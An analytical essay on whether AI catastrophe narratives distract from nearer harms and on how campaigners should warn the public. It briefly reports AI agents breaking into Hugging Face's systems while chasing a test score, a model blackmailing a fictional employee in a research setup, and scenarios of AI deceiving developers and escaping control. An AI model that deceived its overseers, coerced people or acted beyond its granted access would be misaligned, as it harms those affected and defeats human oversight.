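Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings of AI catastrophe make people less concerned about AI's immediate harms. They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total, who were in the United States and Britain according to the University of Zurich. They preregistered the experiments, recording their plans publicly beforehand so that they couldn't choose a convenient analysis afterwards. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms, or emphasised its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made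 people more concerned about catastrophe, but didn't make them less concerned about immediate harms. Overall, people were much more worried about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

This is strong evidence against the simplest version of the claim, that people who become more afraid of extinction become less afraid of bias. It fits YouGov's spring 2026 poll, in which Americans were far more worried about deepfakes than about extinction, despite decades of films about killer machines.

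But people can worry more about one danger without worrying less about another, while any time or money they give to one can't go to the other. Suppose a woman rates her concern about biased decisions at 7 out of 10 and her concern about extinction at 4, and divides a £100 donation in proportion. The campaign against bias gets £64. An alarming headline then raises her concern about extinction to 6, while her concern about bias stays at 7. If she divided another £100 the same way, the campaign against bias would get £54. Hoes and Gilardi would find no distraction in her answers, although the campaign would get £10 less.

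Governments and newsrooms also have limited time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of describing AI in human terms, cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential agendas for governing AI can make documented harms less visible. The review concludes that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but don't show what happens to funding and regulators' attention. According to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), attention to current harms in public debate has not fallen as talk of existential risk has increased, and in some cases it has grown. But attention to current harms might have grown faster without the talk of extinction.

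The headline experiments also don't settle what effect films have. A headline takes seconds to read and makes a claim about the real world, whereas a film lasts two hours and leaves images behind. More importantly, the participants had grown up with science fiction, so comparing the groups can't show what decades of films have taught all of them. Surveys of viewing habits have the same weakness.

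Films might also make people less likely to think of AI's nearer harms without making them less concerned about those harms, an effect Hoes and Gilardi did not test. A viewer may say that biased hiring software worries her a great deal if asked about it, but not think of it when asked to name the dangers of AI. Vicsek and Pinter argue that the bad futures their students described left out nearer problems, especially in the earlier interviews. But they had asked for very negative, long-term futures, which don't naturally include an unfair loan decision. A better test would show a random half of participants a film about an AI uprising and the rest an unrelated film, then ask everyone to name the dangers of AI before showing them a list. If fewer of the people who saw the uprising film named bias or misinformation, the film would have kept some of them from thinking of these harms.

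### When a warning sounds like a film

The opposite worry is that people dismiss a real warning because it reminds them of a film. Vicsek and Pinter suggest this could happen, but they inferred it from how their students talked about films and did not test how people respond to an actual warning.

*Malevolent superintelligence?*, an opinion piece in the London newspaper City AM, rejects Bostrom's arguments as science fiction and describes him as believing that intelligent machines will be hostile to us. It mocks his example of a machine that uses up the world's resources to make paperclips, comparing it to "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", a 1797 poem in which an apprentice enchants a broom to fetch water and can't make it stop. But neither the paperclip machine nor the broom is hostile, and both do harm by carrying on with a harmless task. The writer had found a good story about harm without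 malice and still took Bostrom's argument to be about a malevolent machine.

The resemblance itself is weak evidence against a warning. Storytellers choose plots for excitement, so it is reasonable to be a little suspicious of a forecast that would make a good film. But they have written about so many AI disasters that nearly any real one would resemble something. Suppose 80% of true warnings about AI sound like a film, and 90% of false ones do. Someone who gives a warning a 10% chance of being true should lower this to

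(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 0.09,

or 9%, on noticing that it sounds like a film.

Experiments give little sign that most people overreact in this way. Hoes and Gilardi found that catastrophe headlines raised people's concern about catastrophe. If dismissal were widespread, concern would have stayed the same or fallen. Young and Carpenter's survey on autonomous weapons came closer to testing this. If reminders of killer-robot films had made the danger seem silly, opposition to the weapons should have fallen, but it didn't change significantly in the sample as a whole.

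The best evidence on the other side is that British filmgoers thought extreme climate events less likely after seeing *The Day After Tomorrow*. A film in which a chatbot gains godlike powers overnight could likewise lower estimates of AI risk. But viewers might instead reject the plot and keep a milder worry about AI, as most of the Budapest students did.

An inexpensive experiment could test whether people dismiss an AI danger because it resembles a film. Researchers could give everyone the same expert warning about losing control of AI, add to half the copies a sentence saying that it sounds like *The Terminator*, and compare how likely the two groups thought the danger was. They could then repeat this with a warning about biased decisions, which doesn't resemble any famous film. If the added sentence lowered estimates only for loss of control, the resemblance would be the cause. If it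 lowered both, people would probably be reacting to the mockery.

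## What the evidence means for people who warn about AI

People who want to warn the public about AI have to choose which danger to talk about, and whether to explain it, turn it into a story or film people arguing about it. Campaigners give conflicting advice on these choices, partly because they want different things. Some want people to form accurate beliefs about AI, while others want votes and letters to legislators, and a message can achieve either without the other.

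### Talk about jobs and children

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) advises campaigners to start with harms that people can relate to their own lives. In October 2025, the researchers tested 18 short messages about AI on 1,063 Americans to find out which would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote three messages each on jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. On average, the messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk did worst.

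The poll used a method called maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the 18 messages at random, and the person chose the most and least compelling. Each message appeared about 3,500 times in total. The simplest way to score a message is to take the percentage of those times that people chose it as most compelling and subtract the percentage that they chose it as least compelling. If people chose a message about jobs as most compelling 35% of the time and least compelling 15% of the time, it would score +20.

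The forced choice stops people from calling everything important, as they often do on ordinary rating scales. But the scores only rank the messages against each other. Each question yields one best and one worst message, so the scores average about zero across all messages, and some theme has to come last. The ranking could look the same whether every message moved people to act or none did.

Respondents also only judged the messages. Nobody measured whether the messages changed their beliefs about AI or led them to sign a petition. In a 2018 review, the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe found that people's ratings of how persuasive messages seem identify the more persuasive message only slightly more often than chance.

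Three messages are also a small sample of a theme. One of the mental health messages, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real", did so badly that it pulled down the average for its theme, which would otherwise have been about zero. One badly chosen sentence could also have pulled down the average for existential risk. Existential risk came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24, although Trippenbach and colleagues write in their abstract that it did worst in every demographic group.

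Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on AI. They and their co-authors write that early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, so they had no obvious reason to want such warnings to fail. But the foundation's earlier polling had already pointed to jobs and relationships, and they present the message test as confirming that result.

They suggest that extinction messages are weak because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage best with information they can connect to their own experience. They concede that no experiment has shown that these tendencies affect how people respond to warnings about AI. The claim about death is hard to reconcile with Hoes and Gilardi's finding that headlines about catastrophe raise concern about it.

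Google searches partly support the claim about personal experience. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after the 2023 statement, but those for "AI suicide" jumped in August 2025, after news reports about a 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot and killed himself. Searches for "AI regulation" rose at the same time. As Trippenbach and colleagues admit, searches are volatile and don't predict lasting political engagement.

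Their own survey of about 10,000 people in five countries also complicates the claim. They looked for groups that were worried about AI and likely to act, and recommended two to campaigners. One is the "World Guardians", an estimated 31 million people who vote, sign petitions and often want more regulation. World Guardians feel fairly secure in their own jobs and worry about future generations and the wider world. In focus groups, people who feared for their jobs seldom saw this as a political matter and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The theme that won the message test may therefore lead to less political action than one would expect from its score.

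Trippenbach and colleagues want to reduce catastrophic risks too, and they hope laws against more immediate harms will help. A law prompted by a child's death could require companies to test systems before release, submit to independent audits and accept liability for damage, all of which would also help against larger dangers. They compare this to how separate campaigns on air quality, wildlife and energy grew into a single environmental agenda. They also warn that a campaign could stall after winning parental controls or an age limit. An age limit on chatbots would do nothing about a system that escapes its developer's control.

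### Say that AI could kill everyone

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give the opposite advice in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that developers train AI systems rather than design them, so nobody can choose or check what goals a system ends up with. They expect that a system far more capable than people would pursue its own goals at our expense, and that we would not get a second chance. They conclude that governments should agree to stop anyone from building such a system.

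They argue for saying this publicly because they believe it, and because people need to understand the danger before they will support the remedy, a worldwide halt. Few people would support a halt to protect office jobs, and a campaigner who mentions only lost jobs will get, at best, policies about lost jobs. In a 2025 essay on speaking with courage about AI danger, Soares added that if a speaker sounds embarrassed when she mentions extinction, listeners conclude that the idea is embarrassing. This is plausible, but he relied largely on his own experience of such conversations.

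There is reasonably good evidence that plain warnings of extinction change beliefs, at least over an hour. Soares's talk at Harvard raised the audience's estimates, and the frightening article in Johanna's experiment raised perceived risk more than the hopeful one did. The message test doesn't contradict this, because it compared single short messages, which have no room for reasons, and "everyone dies" sounds strange without them. People who plan to talk about extinction should probably do so where they have time to explain it.

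Frankness also has drawbacks. Readers found Johanna's frightening article less credible, and opponents can quote blunt statements for years. In 2023, Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike to enforce an international agreement. In Techdirt's *The AI Doc’s Falsehoods And False Balance* (2026), the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt quotes the airstrike remark without mentioning the agreement, as a reason to distrust a film that includes an interview with Yudkowsky.

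People who follow the advice to say what they believe will give different warnings. Yudkowsky and Soares are close to certain that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, but the median researcher in the 2023 survey put the chance of extinction or a similar disaster at 5%. A scientist who holds the median view misleads people if she repeats the title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. She can still honestly warn them, because a 5% chance of killing 8.2 billion people amounts to an expected 410 million deaths.

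### Tell better stories

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI and other large-scale dangers, has spent years trying to move discussion of AI risk away from the Terminator. Emilia Javorsky, who directs its Futures programme, recalls in Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* that every article about the institute's early work on AI risk "had a Terminator in it". She objects that people picture a scheming, malevolent machine, when real AI systems have no malice. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face support her point, since they were trying to do well on a test.

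The institute has sponsored more hopeful fiction about AI. Its Worldbuilding Competition asked teams from different professions to imagine futures with friendly AI, and one entry described a central AI that distributes goods fairly. It also helped set up the Blue Sky Scriptwriting Contest, for television scripts about fair uses of AI. The winning script is set in a town where AI serves every resident equally, until a once-in-a-generation murder shakes the residents' confidence. The use of a murder in a hopeful story supports the Budapest student's view that a story where everyone is happy has little drama.

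Scientific American reports no measured effect of these projects on audiences, and an unfilmed script can't have much. A filmed one might help close the imagination gap, which is people's difficulty in describing good AI futures. It might also make people less worried, as a short story about the robot Telenoid made readers find it less eerie. An organisation that warns about AI should therefore care what its stories give people hope about. In Johanna's experiment, an article that offered hope of reducing the risk raised support for regulation at least as much as a frightening one. A drama in which people avert a disaster through a sensible rule might work similarly, but one about a town where AI simply turned out well could lead viewers to think that no rule is needed.

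Some AI researchers have written scenarios, which are invented but argued accounts of how AI may develop. The main example is *AI 2027*, which the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. In it, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses AI to speed up its own research, and each system helps to build a better one. China steals one of the models. OpenBrain's staff then find signs that their newest system has aims of its own and is deceiving them, and the company must decide whether to keep using it with China close behind. The reader can choose between two endings. In one, OpenBrain presses ahead and AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, the company slows down and builds systems that people can monitor, but a small committee ends up with enormous power.

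The scenario comes with notes and separate papers on computing power, the speed of AI research and the goals that AI systems might develop. A reader who doubts that AI could speed up research so much can look up the estimate and argue with it. A screenwriter has no reason to open a story to this kind of checking. The plot shows how fear of a competitor could lead sensible managers to ignore a warning they had understood, which separate papers would not show. Because both endings start from the same events, readers can also see which decision the authors think matters most. But the scenario, like any detailed story, is less probable than the general danger it illustrates, and readers may not notice this.

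The month after *AI 2027* came out, Vice President JD Vance said in an interview that he had read it. But nobody seems to have published a test of its effect on readers' beliefs. The nearest evidence is Field's small experiment, in which specialists who read part of another vivid scenario, *Situational Awareness*, responded much like those who read an ordinary magazine article.

Trippenbach and colleagues suspect that *AI 2027* has little effect on the public because exponential growth feels unrealistic. Suppose that AI systems' output doubles every four months. Someone who sees it rise from 1 to 2 in the first four months and expects the same increase each time will predict 10 after three years, but the true figure is 512. A scenario could help correct this mistake because it takes readers through the growth a few months at a time, so they don't have to work it out themselves. Researchers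 could test this by giving some people the scenario and others a summary of its forecasts, then asking both groups how capable they expect AI to be in three years.

### Make a documentary

*The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* (2026) puts expert argument inside a personal story. Daniel Roher, who directed it with Charlie Tyrell, is about to become a father and wants to know what kind of world his child will live in. He interviews people who expect disaster, then people who expect great benefits, then people who might help him decide between the two views, and finally the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

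Tristan Harris, who appears in the film and co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, told the Associated Press that he hoped it would do for AI what *An Inconvenient Truth* did for climate change. In Democracy Now!'s *The AI Doc* (2026), he said that companies and countries race because each fears losing to the others, and that he thinks the race will change when they are more afraid of everyone losing together. The Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Doc is Now on Netflix + All Major Streaming Platforms* (2026) gives the goal as "massive public pressure" that changes laws and incentives.

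The film begins with extinction, but the campaign attached to it asks for something closer to what Trippenbach and colleagues recommend. The Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Doc*, a web page for people who have seen the film, offers a discussion guide and seven principles, including testing products before release, legal responsibility for harm, protecting meaningful work and a ban on designing AI to mimic people. Another principle calls for international limits on AI, on the grounds that it could be used for surveillance, manipulation and destabilisation. None of the seven mentions extinction or the loss of human control.

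*The AI Doc* reached few people in cinemas. It took $1,271,825 in the United States over two weeks in 786 cinemas, according to The Numbers. At about $12 a ticket, that is some 106,000 people, or one American adult in 2,500, compared with about one in ten for *The Day After Tomorrow*.

The film later came to streaming services, including Netflix in September, when the Center for Humane Technology announced that hundreds of millions of people could now see it. It was not among the ten most watched English-language films in The Futon Critic's *Netflix Top 10* (2026) for 14 to 20 September, when the tenth film, *Shrek*, had 2.2 million views worldwide. The Futon Critic reports that it was also missing the next week, when the tenth film had 2.5 million. So the film had at most about 4.7 million Netflix views in those two weeks. Netflix calculates views by dividing the hours watched by the running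 time. Netflix's *The AI Doc* page shows that the film isn't available in every country, which made the global list harder to reach.

Even if each of those views had been a different American adult, they would amount to 1.7% of American adults. If the film raised each viewer's estimate of extinction risk by 7 points, as the Existential Risk Observatory's videos and articles did, the national average would rise by

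0.017 × 7 ≈ 0.12 points.

Viewers on other services would add to this, and a film can also have an effect through the journalists and legislators who see it. But nobody seems to have published a survey of its viewers, so the 7 points are a guess. The film ends with a code that viewers can scan to join the campaign. The campaigners could publish the number who did so, which would measure action better than any survey.

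Critics attack the film from two sides. Emily Bender, a linguist who was interviewed for it, thinks it feeds hype. In *A tale of two "AI" documentaries*, Muldowney and Bender (2026) argue that people who predict doom and people who predict paradise both promote the idea of an AI far more powerful than the software companies sell. They complain that Roher lets wild claims go unchallenged, such as that AI can find the patterns of the whole universe. They prefer Valerie Veatch's documentary *Ghost in the Machine*, which traces the technology back to the eugenicists who helped found modern statistics and covers the workers behind it and the environmental damage it causes.

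A warning can be true even if it suits companies that want their products to seem powerful. Some of what Muldowney and Bender dismissed as imaginary in January looked much less so by summer, when OpenAI's agents took about 17,000 actions on Hugging Face's systems in two days. Muldowney and Bender's complaint about unchecked claims is stronger, because viewers who can't tell which claims were checked may leave the film more worried but have no good way to judge how worried they should be.

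Weiss-Blatt, who regards fear of AI as a manufactured panic, makes the same complaint with different examples. One interviewee says that an Anthropic model learned on its own to blackmail a fictional employee. Weiss-Blatt replies that the researchers pressured the model and tried hundreds of prompts before they got this result. Nobody taught the model to blackmail anyone, but the researchers built a situation that encouraged it, and the film could have explained this in a sentence. Another interviewee claims that selling a sandwich is more heavily regulated than developing AI, but Weiss-Blatt points out that laws on privacy, discrimination and consumer protection already cover AI.

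Netflix went further in borrowing from fiction in *AI Gone Wild*, its documentary about the Hugging Face break-in, released on 12 October 2026. *New Instadoc Depicts AI Agents’ Unprecedented Hugging Face Cyberattack* (Pozirekides, 2026), an article on Netflix's own site, reports that the agents' conversations are real but that the producers used AI to give the agents voices. Because the agents' written messages contained exclamation marks and emotional words, the producers chose the voices by trial and error to suggest individuals who disagreed and felt awe. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, appears in the film, but he thinks it distorts the attack and that its makers wanted to scare people, according to Benchmark.pl's *Szef Hugging Face krytykuje dokument Netflixa* (2026), which cites TechCrunch. He runs an AI company and has reasons to want calm, but he also knows the attack better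 than most of the audience. The break-in was alarming without the voices, and a viewer who hears an excited agent may conclude that the agents had feelings, which nothing in their messages could establish.

### Persuading people without giving them evidence

In a 2007 essay, *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, Yudkowsky complained that people discuss AI by starting from *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*, as though the films were past cases to learn from. A screenwriter picks events that make a good film, and would have picked the same ones whether or not real AI is dangerous. The film is therefore no evidence either way, and watching it should not change anyone's estimate of the danger. Yudkowsky thought films were bad starting points even for people who know they are invented, because people then discuss how reality would differ from the film without asking why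 the film's version deserved attention in the first place.

If people are wrong to raise their estimates of AI risk because of a film, a campaigner who commissions one for that purpose is exploiting their mistake, even if the danger is real. Stories can also make readers more accepting of false claims, so a story's persuasiveness is not evidence that its message is true.

Yudkowsky has since used fiction himself. The middle part of his book with Soares is a story about an AI called Sable, which escapes its makers and causes human extinction. They set out their argument first and present the story as one way that events could go. They use the story to help readers understand an argument they have already read, which is the best defence of persuasive fiction.

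Using stories to warn people about AI is defensible because people don't always draw the conclusions that their own beliefs support. In The Argument's poll, most voters who thought AI would probably end humanity still left it off their list of top issues. A story can make such a voter take her own estimate seriously without giving her new evidence. Stories can also show how a machine could do terrible harm while pursuing a harmless goal, which many people find hard to see until they have watched it happen to a character. And most people already have a picture of dangerous AI from films such as The Terminator, so a campaigner who avoids fiction on principle leaves that picture in place.

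A story that helps one person follow an argument may simply frighten someone who never hears the argument, and a film's makers can't control which of the two is watching. A fair test is whether the writer could defend, without the story, each belief that the audience is likely to take from it. *AI 2027* does fairly well because the reasons for most of its plot are published, although a reader could still come away too sure of the dates. *The Terminator* does badly because its audience is likely to conclude that dangerous machines will hate us. That is hardly a criticism of its makers, who were trying to entertain people, but it would be a criticism of a campaigner who showed the film as a warning.

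### Accurate beliefs and political action

A campaigner who wants people to hold accurate beliefs can't count every rise in fear as a success. In 2023, the median American's estimate of the risk was already about three times the median AI researcher's. The two groups answered different questions, and the researchers may be wrong. But anyone who wants to raise the public's estimate should be able to explain why the typical researcher's figure is too low, and should mention that researchers disagree.

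People who warn about AI would do better to aim for understanding than fear. After a talk or a film, organisers could test understanding by asking people to explain how a machine without malice might cause a disaster and what would have to go wrong first, then asking again a month later. The talk needn't be elaborate, since a single basic argument seems to persuade people as well as a long conversation does. A scenario can help people remember the steps, but the speaker should say how likely she thinks it is and that the same danger could arise in other ways.

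A campaigner who wants political action often doesn't need to make people more afraid, because most Americans already want more regulation of AI. The campaigner needs to make the issue more salient, and the message should depend on the law they want. Harms to jobs and children are enough to justify a law on testing or liability, so they are the obvious subjects for that campaign. A campaign for a treaty to stop the most powerful systems needs the argument that AI could cause human extinction, since no smaller harm would justify so drastic a step. Some audiences won't find that argument convincing, so the campaigner may have to accept a smaller movement whose members understand what they are asking for.

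Campaigners could cheaply test which message produces action. An organisation with a mailing list could randomly assign each subscriber an appeal about jobs, children or extinction, ask all of them to write the same letter to a legislator, and count the letters each appeal produces. If 2% write in response to one appeal and 3% in response to another, detecting the difference reliably takes about 3,800 people per appeal, or 11,500 for all three. Subscribers are already interested in the subject, so the result might not hold for other people, but it would measure what people did rather than which sentence they preferred. The message test also predates the break-in at Hugging Face, and extinction may sound less abstract now.

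A campaigner who talks about children because she fears extinction should disclose that motive where her audience can find it. Trippenbach and colleagues published their strategy. Weiss-Blatt's most damaging point about *The AI Doc* is that Harris comes across as a neutral guide between the two camps, although his centre had accepted $500,000 from the Future of Life Institute for work that included coordinating messages about existential risk. The grant doesn't weaken his arguments, but viewers who learn of it from an opponent may well stop listening.
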